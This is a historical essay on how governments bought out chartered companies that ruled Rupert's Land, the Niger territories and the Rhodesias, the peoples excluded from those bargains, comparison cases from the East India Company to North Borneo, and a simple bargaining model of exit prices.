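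The rights the companies kept also look more promising in hindsight than they were at the time. The British South Africa Company had once expected to find a second Johannesburg in Southern Rhodesia and never did. In Nyasaland it gave up its claims to land. Owen Kalinga, an earlier historian, thought it did so because it saw little prospect of development there, while Rönnbäck and Ngoma think it knew the claims would not survive a lawsuit. Even the Hudson's Bay Company's farmland brought in little for thirty years. If the wheat boom had never come, its shareholders would have been right to complain about receiving only £300,000.

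### What happened to the companies' influence

A company that kept land or minerals still had a strong interest in what the new government did, but it could no longer make the laws. The Hudson's Bay Company was protected only from special taxes, so municipalities could tax its empty land like anyone else's. Its land commissioner, Charles Brydges, complained in 1885 that the municipalities employed far too many officials and that politicians used these officials as their agents. He also had trouble collecting debts, because the speculators who owed the company money for Winnipeg lots included about half the members of the provincial legislature.

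The Hudson's Bay Company did have influence in national politics. Donald Smith, who organised its land department in the 1870s, sat in the Canadian Parliament and helped to finance the Canadian Pacific Railway. As Lord Strathcona, he was both governor of the company and Canada's High Commissioner in London for almost two decades. Even so, the company paid more than a third of its land revenue in local taxes, which suggests that these connections did not give it control of the governments that had replaced it.

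The Niger company's successors needed allies in Nigeria less because their income depended on a British promise. That promise protected them for fifty years, but it made the payments easy to attack once MPs began asking what Nigeria got for them. Creech Jones, for example, opposed the payments as a backbencher in 1942, and by the time Nigeria bought out the claim in 1950, he had been Colonial Secretary for more than three years.

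The British South Africa Company depended on political influence far more than the others. Its income came from a single right of doubtful validity, which only a friendly government would defend. Ngoma's thesis describes how the company kept lobbying London, supported white-minority parties and attached significant conditions when Northern Rhodesia's government asked it for a loan for African housing. This approach had worked while settlers and British officials controlled the territory, but in January 1964 the African nationalist Kenneth Kaunda, whose opponents the company had supported for years, became prime minister.

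Ngoma calls the result "obsolescing political legitimacy", meaning that a firm's close ties to one regime become a liability when the next regime considers its predecessor illegitimate. In a later article, *Black power vs. white capital* (2026), Ngoma argues that the parties to the 1964 settlement therefore disagreed about whether the company had ever had a legitimate right to sell, as well as about the price.

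A simpler explanation is that the company lost because power had shifted. An independent Zambia could have cancelled the royalties however the company had acquired them, so the company would have had to accept almost any offer. But the new government left the copper mines in private hands until it announced their nationalisation in 1969. That supports Ngoma's argument, though Zambia also needed the mining companies to produce copper, whereas it could collect a royalty without the British South Africa Company.

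The directors had expected this and had been moving their money elsewhere. Time reported that only $32 million of the company's $186 million in investments remained in Northern Rhodesia. The rest included South African gold mines, Italian rubber manufacturing and a minority holding in the Hudson's Bay Company.

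## Who was left out of the bargains, and who ruled next?

In these bargains, the buyers and sellers decided who would govern millions of other people. The shareholders of the Hudson's Bay Company voted on the surrender of Rupert's Land, and those of the British South Africa Company voted on the settlement of 1923. Most of the people in these territories had no vote on either bargain, and the people of the Niger had none on theirs.

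All three buyouts ended company rule, but they didn't necessarily make the people governed better able to challenge or replace their rulers. The next government might treat them more mildly than the company had, or it might just have more power over them.

### The resistance at Red River

About 12,000 people lived in the Red River colony in 1870. More than four-fifths were Métis, a people who emerged from the fur trade, or had other mixed Indigenous and European ancestry. The University of Saskatchewan's *Rupert's Land Transfer* notes that nobody consulted the Métis or the First Nations about the sale.

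Canadian surveyors started work before Canada owned Rupert's Land. On 11 October 1869 a group of Métis, including the 24-year-old Louis Riel, stopped a survey party on a Métis farmer's hay land. Three weeks later they turned back William McDougall, who had helped negotiate the purchase and was arriving to govern. They also occupied Upper Fort Garry.

The Canadian government then refused to accept the territory or pay the £300,000 until Britain could hand it over peacefully. This gave bargaining power to people who had no place in the London talks. Riel's provisional government sent delegates to Ottawa, and the Manitoba Act of May 1870 met several of their demands. The Canadian Encyclopedia credits the resistance with bringing Manitoba into Canada as a province. The Act gave Manitoba an elected legislature, protected the use of French and English in the legislature and the courts, and reserved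 1.4 million acres for the children of Métis families. But the new province was small, and Ottawa kept control of its ungranted land. An appointed governor and council would rule the rest of Rupert's Land.

Canada and Britain also sent soldiers. In March, Riel's government had executed Thomas Scott, a prisoner from Ontario, and many people there wanted revenge. About 1,200 troops under Colonel Garnet Wolseley reached Upper Fort Garry in August, and Riel fled just before they arrived.

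The Métis had much less to bargain with after that. Ottawa took about ten years to distribute the children's land. By then speculators had bought many of the claims, and many families had moved west. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the government had not carried out the grant as the honour of the Crown required.

In law, the Métis had as firm a promise as the company did. A British Act of 1871 confirmed the Manitoba Act and prevented the Canadian Parliament from changing it. The company also waited decades for much of its land, but it could afford to wait for prices to rise, while many Métis families could not. In 1885 Riel led a second resistance, farther west, which the University of Saskatchewan traces to Canada's neglect of Métis land rights. Canadian troops defeated the resistance, and the government hanged Riel.

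### The claim to the £300,000

Under the bargain of 1869, Canada took over responsibility for Indigenous claims to compensation. Many potential claimants heard about the sale only afterwards. Martin, in *How much did Canada 'pay' First Nations for the prairies?*, quotes a message that the Cree chief Sweet Grass sent in 1871: "We heard our lands were sold and we did not like it." Sweet Grass added that nobody had a right to sell them. In the copy on the Electric Canadian website, he also says that the fur-bearing animals were disappearing and that his people were poor and wanted help. So he had reasons to negotiate even though he rejected the sale.

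Canada made seven treaties with First Nations between 1871 and 1877. For Treaty 4, its commissioners met the Cree and the Saulteaux, a western Ojibwe people, at the Qu'Appelle Lakes in September 1874. Alexander Morris, Canada's chief negotiator, printed shorthand notes of the talks in *The Qu'Appelle Treaty, or Number Four*. The commissioners' secretary took the notes and heard the Indigenous speeches through an interpreter. The notes are one side's record, but they contain a direct challenge to the sale of 1869.

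The commissioners had made it easy to confuse the government with the company. They were staying at the company's post, and one of them was a retired company officer. The Cree and Saulteaux refused to meet on the company's reserve because they could not speak freely there, so the commissioners moved the conference tent.

*Bounty and Benevolence*, a history of Saskatchewan's treaties, names Otahaoman, known as the Gambler, as a leading Saulteaux speaker. On 12 September he refused to discuss the government's offer until the commissioners dealt with the company. He objected that somebody had surveyed land for the company around the post without telling either people. They had only allowed it to put up a store, he said, and had now learned that the Queen had given it the land. "The Company have stolen our land," he told Morris, explaining that he meant the earth, trees, grass and stones. Morris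 answered that the Great Spirit had made these for all his children, so using them was not stealing, but he also insisted that the land belonged to the Queen.

Then a chief named Pis-qua pointed at the company's officer and said the company had told him it had sold its land for £300,000. "We want that money," he said.

Morris replied that the Queen had paid the company for taking away its valuable right to stop other people from trading. The chiefs would have had little claim to the payment if it had covered only that right, but it also covered the company's land, and it came from Canada, which now wanted the same land from the chiefs.

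The chiefs also asked that the company trade only at its posts and that their debts to it be cancelled. The commissioners refused but raised the one-time cash present from $8 to $12 a head, to match an earlier treaty. On 15 September the chiefs signed away about 75,000 square miles in return for reserves, some other help and $5 a year for each person. They had been divided. Morris reported that some Saulteaux had threatened chiefs who wanted to negotiate, and had cut down a Cree chief's tent over his head. Officials who returned the next year found that many people who had missed the talks thought no treaty had yet been made.

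Canada's leaders gave conflicting accounts of what they had bought and from whom. Martin quotes Sir John A. Macdonald telling Parliament in 1875 that Canada had purchased the whole North-West from the company. At a party rally in 1882, Macdonald said Indigenous people had owned the land for centuries until Canada purchased it from them. In 1888 the Privy Council ruled that the Crown had owned the land all along. Martin thinks the earlier confusion probably helped the chiefs a little, because Canada had at least assumed they had something to sell.

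Canada then governed the plains much more closely than the company had. Taylor (1985), in *Treaty Research Report*, describes the company's rule as "shadowy", and an officer whom Canada sent to the Saskatchewan country in 1871 found no executive government there. In practice, most plains peoples had governed themselves. The Indian Act of 1876 put their reserves under federal control, and after 1885 officials often demanded that people carry a pass to leave them. Until 1960, most First Nations people could not vote in federal elections without giving up their legal status. Canada also offered some protection that the company had not. Morris told the chiefs that American traders had shot twenty-five Indigenous people, and that the Queen was sending mounted police to prevent more killings.

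### Treaties on the Niger and the rising at Brass

The local rulers who had signed treaties with the Royal Niger Company received none of the £865,000. John Dillon counted 396 of these treaties and read some of the standard forms to the Commons. According to Hansard, a ruler who signed the first form ceded his whole territory for ever, in recognition of the benefits of dealing with the company. In return, the company promised not to interfere with local laws, and not to take private property without agreeing a price with the owner.

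Dillon said there was no record that the company had paid anything for the treaties. Henry Labouchere counted fifty for which it had paid nothing, and said Britain was now taking over yearly payments the company had agreed to make. The company's accounts did include subsidies, so Dillon probably exaggerated. His better argument was that if the treaties were valid, Britain would have to keep their promise to respect local law, and if they were not, he could not see why it should pay for them. Dillon wanted to pay the company less, but his amendment would not have given the difference to the chiefs. In the same speech he called the people of the Niger "helpless, silent, inarticulate races".

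Four years earlier, the traders of Brass, in the Niger Delta, had attacked the company. They had long bought palm oil up the river, but they lived just outside the company's territory. The company therefore treated them as foreigners and made them buy expensive licences and pay duties, which shut them out of most of their old markets. On 29 January 1895 their king, Frederick William Koko, led more than a thousand men in canoes against the company's depot at Akassa. They wrecked the depot, killed about two dozen of its African employees and took prisoners, some of whom they later killed. The Royal Navy burned Koko's capital the following month.

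London sent Sir John Kirk to investigate. The rising was one of Lord Salisbury's reasons for ending company rule, so the people of Brass helped remove the company, but they had no part in the settlement. The Act gave nothing to the people whose business the company had disrupted, although part of the £150,000 compensated the company for disruption of its own.

After 1900, traders no longer had to pay customs duties to a competitor, but the new colonial government was much stronger than the company. The company had claimed rights over Sokoto, the largest Muslim state in the north, without ever governing it. Britain's new administration in Northern Nigeria, under Frederick Lugard, conquered Kano and Sokoto in 1903 and then ruled largely through their emirs. Millions of people in the north first came under effective foreign rule after the buyout. The buyout did not reduce outsiders' power over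 them, though France or Germany might have conquered them if Britain had not.

### Concessions and the African claim in Rhodesia

*From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* names three concessions on which the British South Africa Company based its claims to land and minerals. The kings who granted them had good reason to complain about all three.

- **Rudd, 1888.** Lobengula granted all the minerals in his kingdom to Charles Rudd, an associate of Cecil Rhodes, for £100 a month, 1,000 rifles with ammunition, and a gunboat. The missionary who interpreted reported a spoken promise that no more than ten white men would come to dig. The written concession did not include that limit, and Lobengula tried to withdraw it in 1889.
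- **Lochner, 1890.** Lewanika, king of the Lozi in what is now western Zambia, granted mineral and trading rights for £2,000 a year. He believed he was getting the Queen's protection, and protested when he learned that he had dealt with a company.
- **Lippert, 1891.** Lobengula thought that Edward Lippert was the company's rival, but Lippert had already arranged to sell the concession to Rhodes's side.

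In the 1918 land case, the Privy Council judges acknowledged that Lobengula "but dimly understood" the concessions white visitors wanted from him. The Crown had approved the Rudd and Lippert concessions anyway. Lawyers for the African inhabitants argued that their clients had owned the land before the company came and still owned it. The judges were unsure what individual rights Lobengula's subjects had held, and quoted an earlier court's view that separate ownership of land was foreign to the Matabele. They concluded that the Crown had replaced any rights that existed before the conquest of 1893 with a system designed for white settlement.

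The lack of European-style property counted against the Africans' claim, as it had against the company's. It did not count against the Crown's claim, which rested on conquest.

Funding for the case was also unequal. Leo Amery, the junior colonial minister, gave the costs in Hansard (1919). The settlers' representatives had spent about £10,000, of which the colony's public funds had so far covered up to £5,000. Africans paid taxes into those funds, but the company refused to ask the Legislative Council to cover their case, which cost roughly £7,000. A British charity, the Anti-Slavery and Aborigines' Protection Society, had to pay for it. Amery assured MPs that the Crown fully safeguarded African interests, although the Crown had claimed the same land as the Africans in court and won.

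Africans could still live on the unalienated land outside their reserves, but William Ormsby-Gore confirmed in Hansard (1923) that they had to pay a small rent. That October, the land passed to a government the settlers had elected.

### An electorate of 18,810

Lee's *The origins of the Rhodesian Responsible Government Movement* gives Southern Rhodesia's population in 1923 as 33,000 whites and about a million Africans. Her later article in *Rhodesian History* reports 18,810 registered voters for the 1922 referendum, fewer than two per hundred inhabitants. Fewer than 9,000 people voted for responsible government.

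The voting law did not mention race, but it set financial and literacy tests that excluded nearly all Africans. When Arthur Creech Jones asked how many Africans were on the electoral roll, a minister gave the 1933 figure of 58 (Hansard, 1936). If the number in 1922 was similar, Africans made up about three in every thousand voters.

The Colonial Office saw the difficulty in advance. *Southern Rhodesia and responsible government* quotes the official Sir Henry Lambert, who wrote in 1919 that there was no precedent for giving such powers to "30 000 whites ruling a million blacks". In 1927 Winston Churchill told a future prime minister of the colony, "I still don't know why I did it."

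Britain kept the power to block laws that discriminated against Africans, but never formally used it. In 1930 the settlers' parliament passed the Land Apportionment Act, which reserved about half the colony's land for whites, and Britain approved it. By December 1965 the colony had 219,000 Europeans and just over 4 million Africans, according to an estimate in Hansard (1965).

The settlers' government, led by Ian Smith, had declared independence from Britain the month before to avoid majority rule. *Countering Unilateral Declaration of Independence* recounts that the UN Security Council condemned the "usurpation of power by a racist settler minority". Britain revoked the assembly's powers, and the Privy Council held in *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1969) that Smith's government was unlawful. But Smith controlled the army, the police and most of the officials, and his government survived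 until 1979, through a guerrilla war that killed at least 20,000 people.

The company could never have defied Britain like this, because it needed ministers to approve its laws and protect its mineral rights, and its directors and many of its shareholders lived within reach of British courts. Britain could overrule the company, but it eventually lost that power over the government it put in the company's place in Southern Rhodesia.

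### Could people change the next government?

The best argument for the transfers is that a public government can be reformed. A company answers to its shareholders, while ministers have to answer questions in Parliament and may lose an election. A rough test of this argument is how long the people left out of the bargains waited for a vote.

| Territory | Next government | When most of those left out could vote in national elections | Wait |
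|---|---|---|---|
| Rupert's Land | Canada, 1870 | 1960, for First Nations people | 90 years |
| Niger territories | British colonial government, 1900 | 1959, though women in the north had to wait longer | 59 years |
| Southern Rhodesia | Settler government, 1923 | 1979, in an election the guerrilla movements rejected, then 1980 | 56 years |
| Northern Rhodesia | British colonial government, 1924 | 1964 | 40 years |

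These waits were so long that few adults who lived through a handover can have benefited from the reforms. The buyouts did not cause the reforms, since colonies that never had a chartered company also won independence in the 1950s and 1960s.

Questions in Parliament achieved little by themselves. MPs had also questioned ministers about the companies, and they had less success once Southern Rhodesia had its own government. In 1936 Creech Jones asked for a promise that Britain would oppose racial discrimination in the colony's voting laws, and the minister dismissed the question as hypothetical.

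Courts sometimes helped those left out. The Privy Council's *Amodu Tijani v The Secretary, Southern Provinces* (1921) concerned a chief in Lagos whose land the colonial government had taken for public use. The judges recognised his community's rights in the land and held that the government had to compensate him on that basis. The company had never owned this land, but the same court had rejected the African claim in Rhodesia three years earlier.

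The two Rhodesias show that it mattered more whether Britain could still change the constitution and enforce the change. The same company gave up both within six months, to different successors. *Labor and Capital on the African Copperbelt* finds that Colonial Office rule at first did little to change Northern Rhodesia. The government moved Africans into reserves, mostly on poor land, where overcrowding and food shortages pushed them into wage labor. In 1953 Britain joined the territory to Southern Rhodesia and Nyasaland in a federation, despite African protests.

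But London still controlled Northern Rhodesia's constitution. In 1961 it proposed one that would have produced an African majority in the legislature, then weakened the plan under pressure from the federation's prime minister. Kenneth Kaunda's party responded with a civil disobedience campaign, and Britain revised the constitution again. African parties won two-thirds of the vote in October 1962, and the territory became independent as Zambia two years later. Africans in Southern Rhodesia had to fight a war for majority rule and got it about sixteen years after Zambia's independence.

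The two territories differed in settler numbers as well as in Colonial Office rule. Northern Rhodesia had only about 3,500 settlers in 1921, roughly a tenth as many as Southern Rhodesia, so its settlers were less able to demand power in the 1920s or hold on to it in the 1960s. Even so, ministers chose who would replace the company. Voters in Southern Rhodesia's referendum could not choose direct rule from London, which Northern Rhodesia received.

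## Was payment necessary, or would the companies have lost power anyway?

All three companies stopped governing in return for money, but that doesn't show that the money made them stop. Looking only at buyouts leaves out any company that refused every offer and kept governing, and any that lost power without being paid. Comparing the three with such companies could show whether payment mattered.

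Five other private rulers lost their territories between 1858 and 1946. They differed in who could remove them, whether they had money, and what they received.

| Ruler | Who could remove it | Finances | Payment | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, 1858 | Parliament, by an ordinary Act | Shareholders had a guaranteed income from Indian revenue | Nothing new | Petitions to both Houses |
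| Imperial British East Africa Company, 1895 | British ministers, who could question its charter | Nearly insolvent | £250,000 | Over the price |
| Leopold II's Congo Free State, 1908 | Nobody by law, though Belgium and other powers could press him | Profitable, but with large debts | 95.5 million francs (about £3.8 million), besides the debts Belgium took over | Years of delay |
| Mozambique Company, 1942 | Portugal, by letting the concession run out | Able to continue as a business | Nothing for the governing powers | No serious conflict |
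| British North Borneo Company, 1946 | Britain | Unable to pay for rebuilding after the war | £1.4 million, set by an arbitrator | Over the price |

### The East India Company

The East India Company ruled far more people than the three other British companies together, and it had its own armies. It is a useful test of whether payment was necessary because it gave up its trade in 1834 as part of a bargain, but gave up its government in 1858 without one.

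Charles Grant, the minister responsible for India, explained that bargain to the Commons in June 1833. According to Hansard, the company would close its trading business, including its monopoly of the China trade, and surrender its property, but it would govern India for another twenty years. Its shareholders would keep their dividend of £630,000 a year, which was 10.5 per cent on £6 million of stock. After forty years Parliament could end the dividend by paying £100 for every £5 5s. of yearly income, or £12 million in all. If Parliament took away the government of India after the twenty years, the company could ask for its capital then.

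Sir Robert Peel asked whether Britain would be liable for the money. Grant said that it would come entirely from the revenues of India. £630,000 was a little under 3 per cent of the Indian government's yearly income.

The company valued its commercial assets at £19 million in 1833 and later told Parliament, according to Hansard, that it had handed over more than £15 million in exchange for the annuity. Grant thought the accounts too tangled to examine and preferred a compromise. The Spectator objected that the company had paid itself 10.5 per cent "with ludicrous uniformity" for forty years, whether it made a profit or not, and had no right to go on receiving it. On either view, the annuity paid for the company's trade and property, and the company kept its government.

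The terms improved as the two sides bargained. In March 1833, The Spectator reported an offer of fifteen more years of government and a reserve fund of £1.2 million to secure the shareholders' money. By June, The Spectator's *News of the Week* had the figures at twenty years and £2 million. (Hansard prints the fund as £12 million, probably by confusion with the redemption price. A fund of £2 million would have grown to £12 million in forty years at about 4.6 per cent interest.)

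The *Government Of India Act, 1833* left the East India Company holding its property in trust for the Crown and reserved Parliament's full power to make laws for India. The company's twenty-year term was due to end in April 1854. In 1853 Parliament renewed its rule without a fixed term, "until Parliament should otherwise provide", so an ordinary Act could then end it at any time.

Parliament passed that Act after the Indian rebellion of 1857. Lord Palmerston's government told the company it would introduce a bill to end its rule. When the directors objected, ministers declined to give reasons. According to Hansard, the peer who presented the company's petition in February 1858 called the ministers' reply brief, "not to say contemptuous". The Spectator reported that Palmerston then told the Commons he thought the existing arrangements inconvenient and harmful, but was not accusing the company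 of any misconduct.

John Stuart Mill, the philosopher and a senior company official, had drafted the petition, and sixteen of the eighteen directors had approved it. The shareholders adopted it with about four dissenters. In it, the company argued that ministers had held final authority over Indian policy since the 1780s, so it made no sense to blame the company for the rebellion and give its powers to the government that had overruled it. The company asked for an inquiry and for delay. Palmerston fell from office that month, but his opponents took up the same policy. The company petitioned again in July. According to Hansard, Lord Shaftesbury presented this last petition while saying that he disagreed with it.

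The *Act for the Better Government of India* of 2 August 1858 transferred the East India Company's territories, property and armed forces to the Crown without extra payment. The shareholders kept their dividend, still charged on Indian revenue alone. Some directors also gained, because the directors could elect seven members of a new fifteen-man council to advise the minister for India, each paid £1,200 a year. If they refused to elect anyone, the Queen could appoint seven directors herself. Parliament was willing to make these concessions, but it did not need the directors' consent.

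The East India Company lost the government of India within six months of its first petition, despite objecting almost unanimously. Its shareholders had secured their money twenty-five years earlier, so they may have stopped at petitions because they had little left to fight for. But it is hard to see what else they could have done. Much of the company's Bengal army had mutinied, and the company itself had noted in the petition that Britain had sent an "overwhelming" force to India.

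The more awkward resistance came from men who did not benefit from the dividend. In 1859 European soldiers in the company's regiments protested because the government had moved them into the Crown's service without the bounty a new recruit would receive. The Act had preserved their pay and conditions, but they thought they had enlisted with one employer and were being handed to another. About 10,000 of them took their discharge and went home. Paying a company's owners can therefore leave its soldiers dissatisfied.

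The shareholders had no reason to ask for their capital early, because their dividend yielded 5.25 per cent a year on the redemption price, when British government stock paid little more than 3. Parliament did have reason to redeem the dividend early, and in March 1873, at the first opportunity, it gave notice that it would do so on 30 April 1874 (Hansard prints the order). According to Hansard, the Duke of Argyll, then the minister for India, said the company was "only a shadow" but still a heavy burden on the Indian government.

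Even as a shell, the East India Company asked to put its case against the bill to dissolve it, and its shareholders complained about handing over their security fund before they had received their money. Hansard records ministers telling the Commons that they had met the main objection. The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* ended the dividend and provided for the company's dissolution, which followed in 1874. By then forty years of dividends had come to about £25 million, none of which had depended on the company agreeing to give up India.

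### The East Africa Company's £250,000

The Imperial British East Africa Company received its charter in 1888 to govern what is now Kenya, and it then expanded into Uganda. It ran out of money and withdrew from Uganda in 1893. A year later it held two posts in the interior and a lease from the Sultan of Zanzibar on a ten-mile-wide strip of coast.

Sir Edward Grey, the junior Foreign Office minister, recalled in August 1894 that the company had first asked for about £300,000. He had made no definite offer because the two sides were too far apart. If they could not agree, he said, according to Hansard, the government would have to consider the company's position under its charter "and the duties which that Charter involved". This was a polite threat, because the company could no longer afford to carry out those duties.

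In March 1895 the company accepted £250,000. The sultan would pay £200,000 for the coastal lease and the company's assets, and Britain would pay £50,000 for the company's work in the interior. According to Hansard, William Lawrence, a Liverpool MP with an interest in the sale, soon urged ministers to hurry and relieve shareholders who were "already seriously impoverished".

Zanzibar's share saved Britain less than it seemed to. According to Hansard for June 1895, Britain would pay the sultan 3 per cent a year on his £200,000 and take over the company's yearly rent of £11,000 for the coast, a total of £17,000 a year. Customs duties on the coast already brought in £15,000, so ministers expected the territory to cover nearly all of the cost.

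Ministers denied that they owed the company a full refund, saying it had never had an arrangement in which the government took all the risk and the company kept all the hope of profit. They also described the company as "anxious to dispose" of its rights, so no payment was needed to persuade it to leave.

The British government still had a reason to pay, because it had just declared a protectorate over Uganda and the road there ran through the company's territory. If the company had collapsed, its posts along the road might have stood empty until someone organised a replacement. Under the agreement, the government took over the working posts and many of the staff. The £50,000 secured a fixed date and an orderly handover, but the company's poverty would have forced it out sooner or later.

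Four years later Britain paid far more to the Royal Niger Company, which made good profits and wanted to stay. In Hansard, John Dillon complained of the contrast and guessed that East Africa had already cost Britain £5 million since the purchase. Ministers would have offered the Niger company more either to buy off an owner who could afford to hold out or simply to buy a more valuable business, so the contrast does not show why they paid.

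### King Leopold's price

Leopold II, King of the Belgians, held the Congo Free State as his own possession. Other governments recognised it in 1885, and the Belgian parliament had no authority over it. He had his own army there and, from the 1890s, a large income from rubber, which his officials and concession companies collected through forced labour, hostage-taking and killing.

No court or parliament could lawfully dismiss Leopold. In 1890 Belgium had obtained an option to annex the Congo after ten years, in return for a loan, but in 1901 he persuaded his ministers not to use it. The pressure came from outside. Roger Casement, a British consul, published a report on the atrocities in 1904, and E. D. Morel organised a campaign in Britain and the United States. Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry, apparently expecting it to clear him, but it confirmed much of what Casement had written.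 In February 1908 Grey, now Foreign Secretary, told the Commons that the Congo State had morally forfeited its right to recognition.

Leopold gave way slowly, bargaining to the end to keep the revenues of the Crown Foundation, an estate he had carved out of roughly a tenth of the Congo. A treaty of November 1907 would have handed the country to Belgium and left the foundation's interests largely intact. Belgian politicians would not accept that, and in March 1908 the two sides signed an additional agreement that abolished the foundation.

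Most of the money came at this stage. Belgium agreed to spend 45.5 million francs on Leopold's unfinished building projects, many of them in Belgium. It also promised him 50 million francs, in yearly instalments, as a mark of gratitude for his sacrifices on behalf of the Congo. It charged this second sum to the Congo itself. Belgium also took over about 110 million francs of the Free State's debt. Leopold spent part of the summer of 1908 having the state's archives burned, and Belgium annexed the territory on 15 November.

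Of the five endings, the Congo's is the one where payment is most likely to have mattered. Belgium needed Leopold's signature, and the extra 95.5 million francs changed what he was allowed to keep, because he accepted the end of the Crown Foundation in return. But he had already agreed to give up the government of the Congo in the November treaty, before the extra money was offered.

Without a deal, Leopold might have kept the Congo for longer, though perhaps not much longer. He was seventy-three at the annexation and died thirteen months later, and his 1889 will left the Congo to Belgium. He could have changed the will, and even a year mattered to people living under forced labour, so an earlier exit had some value. But the new Belgian administration took several years to dismantle the rubber system.

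### Mozambique and North Borneo

Portugal chartered the Mozambique Company in 1891 to govern the central part of the colony, around the port of Beira, because the Portuguese state could not afford to. Much of the company's capital was British and French. Portugal granted the concession for a fixed term, which it later extended to fifty years.

By the time the term ran out, António Salazar's dictatorship ruled Portugal and wanted no private governments in its empire. Its Colonial Act of 1930 barred new grants of administrative powers to companies. A chartered company in northern Mozambique had already lost its territory in 1929. In July 1942 the state took over the Mozambique Company's territory, and the company continued as a business with its plantations and trading interests.

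Portugal did not have to buy back the governing powers because they had lapsed. Any settlement over buildings or other property would have been a separate matter. The deadline achieved what payment achieved elsewhere, but it took half a century and depended on a government that wanted the territory back and was there to enforce it. A weaker or more indulgent government could have extended the term again.

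The British North Borneo Company had ruled what is now Sabah, in Malaysia, since 1881. After the Japanese occupation it could not afford to rebuild, and it passed its territory to the Crown in July 1946, before the full price was settled. In March 1949, almost three years after the company had stopped governing, an arbitrator awarded it £1.4 million for its remaining claims. It had turned down an offer of £2.2 million, and its shares fell from 17s. to 9s. 6d. overnight.

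### Did the money buy the exit or only its terms?

Payment may have persuaded the companies to give up power they would otherwise have fought to keep. Or their rule may have been ending anyway, and payment only determined how much they left with and how cooperatively they went.

The order of events mostly supports the view that exit came before payment. British ministers decided to abolish the East India Company's rule before they would discuss it with the directors. North Borneo changed hands before the arbitrator had named a sum, and Leopold signed away the Congo before he received his extra francs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can give something up early if they trust that they'll be paid later. The North Borneo directors knew that compensation was coming, and they might have behaved differently if Britain had announced in 1946 that it would pay nothing.

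The ability to resist also doesn't explain the prices very well. The East India Company had by far the largest army and received nothing new in 1858. The sums seem to have depended on property instead. Shareholders in London could not expect to keep an empire against Parliament's wishes, but they could expect British ministers to respect a lease, a debt or a title to land, and could go to court if ministers did not. A state could take the power to govern by passing a law or revoking a charter, but taking land and minerals the same way would have alarmed other investors in the empire.

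Of the three main buyouts, the one on the Niger needed payment least, because the charter allowed the Crown to revoke it at will. Ministers paid largely because they thought it fair. In Southern Rhodesia the company already wanted to leave, and much of the money paid a debt that the Privy Council had recognised. Without a deal, the settlers would still have had their government, but the land would have been tied up in litigation.

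Of the three cases, Rupert's Land best supports the view that payment was necessary. The Act of 1868 required the Hudson's Bay Company's consent, and the company had refused repeated offers for more than five years. Without the £300,000 and the land grant, it would probably have refused again. But the company had asked in 1863 to give up its governing duties at Red River, and it insisted on payment only for the land. Parliament could also have passed another Act to override the company, as it had for India ten years earlier. That might have taken a year or two, or a government nervous about property might never have tried. Nobody can say how long Canada would have waited, and a few years' delay might have mattered a great deal because ministers feared American annexation.

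Payment is therefore most likely to have changed the timing, but these cases are poor evidence of how much. No chartered company governs a territory today, whether or not it was paid, so over a long enough period payment will always seem to have made no difference to the outcome. To estimate how many years sooner payment ended company rule, one would need pairs of similar companies under similar pressure, with only one company in each pair offered money. The East Africa and Niger companies are the closest to such a pair, but both received offers.

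Every buyer in these cases could also threaten the seller. Grey hinted at the charter while discussing a price, and Granville could still turn to the Judicial Committee when he proposed his terms for Rupert's Land. When a company accepts an offer from a government that could ruin it, we can't tell how much was due to the money and how much to the threat, and more cases of the same kind wouldn't help. The East India Company's case shows that compulsion could work without a new payment. To show that payment could work without compulsion, we would need a ruler whom nobody could remove and who sold anyway. Leopold comes closest, but he was king of a small country that depended on its neighbours' goodwill.

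## Why would a ruler accept payment to leave?

Leopold II sold the Congo although nobody could lawfully dismiss him, and the Royal Niger Company reached a deal with ministers who could have revoked its charter without compensation. Both had to compare the offer with their outside option, meaning what they could expect if they refused. A small bargaining model shows how that comparison sets a price, and why some rulers would refuse any price a government could afford.

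### The lowest acceptable price

Suppose a government offers to buy a ruler's governing rights. If the ruler refuses and stays in power, everything it has is worth V. If it refuses and the government then strips it of its rights, it is left with L. The chance of the second outcome is q. If the ruler accepts, it receives a price, P, and keeps retained rights worth K. A ruler that cares only about the average result will accept when:

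P + K ≥ (1 − q)V + qL

Let V be 100, L be 20, K be 60 and q be 30 per cent. Refusing is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20, or 76. The retained rights are worth 60, so the lowest price the ruler will accept is 16. Changing one or two of these figures changes the price a great deal.

| Chance of losing the rights | Value of retained rights | Chance that the buyer pays | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | Certain | 16 |
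| None | 60 | Certain | 40 |
| None | 0 | Certain | 100 |
| 30% | 60 | 50% | 32 |

With these values, the price falls by 8 for every ten-percentage-point rise in danger. At 50 per cent, the ruler would leave in exchange for the retained rights, without any payment.

The numbers are invented, but the terms have counterparts in the historical cases. For the Royal Niger Company, V included the profits of its monopoly, less what it lost on government. L is not always zero, since the East India Company's shareholders kept their dividend in 1858. Lord Granville raised q for the Hudson's Bay Company when he threatened to send its title to the judges. The company's K was about 7 million acres. Leopold received a higher P to make up for a lower K, because Belgium added money when he agreed to give up the Crown Foundation.

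V can also fall until no payment is necessary. If it drops from 100 to 70, refusing is worth only 55, less than the retained rights are worth. The British South Africa Company was probably near that position after the 1918 judgment ruled out profits from the land. But a ruler that would leave for nothing has no reason to tell the buyer, and the company still asked for money, partly because it believed Britain owed it a debt.

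The government must also find the price acceptable. Suppose ending the ruler's power is worth at most 50 to the government. It cannot pay 100, but it can pay 16 and let the ruler keep rights worth 60 to the ruler, provided the government values those rights at 34 or less. British and Canadian ministers could make such bargains because they saw little value in the rights at the time.

In the model, power is a source of income, which describes a company better than a king. Some rulers enjoy ruling, or fear prison or revenge once they stop. They would need a much higher price to leave, and if the fear is strong enough, no treasury could pay it. Most company directors lived in London and could expect to stay there safely after the charter ended.

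### Promises to someone who has given up power

In the last row of the table, the ruler thinks there is only an even chance that the buyer will pay, so it demands 32 instead of 16. If the ruler has the same doubt about whether the buyer will respect its retained rights, the price rises to 92. Raising the price may not work, because a larger debt gives the buyer more reason to break its promise.

This is the commitment problem Sir Edmund Head described in 1868, when he protested that the Hudson's Bay Company would be at Canada's mercy after a transfer. It also conflicts with an optimistic theory of politics. According to *The Political Coase Theorem*, which reports a laboratory test of that theory, people who can bargain without cost should agree on efficient policies however much bargaining power each has. (The name comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who made a similar argument about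 private disputes.) If everyone else gains more from a ruler's departure than the ruler loses, they should be able to compensate the ruler and still be better off.

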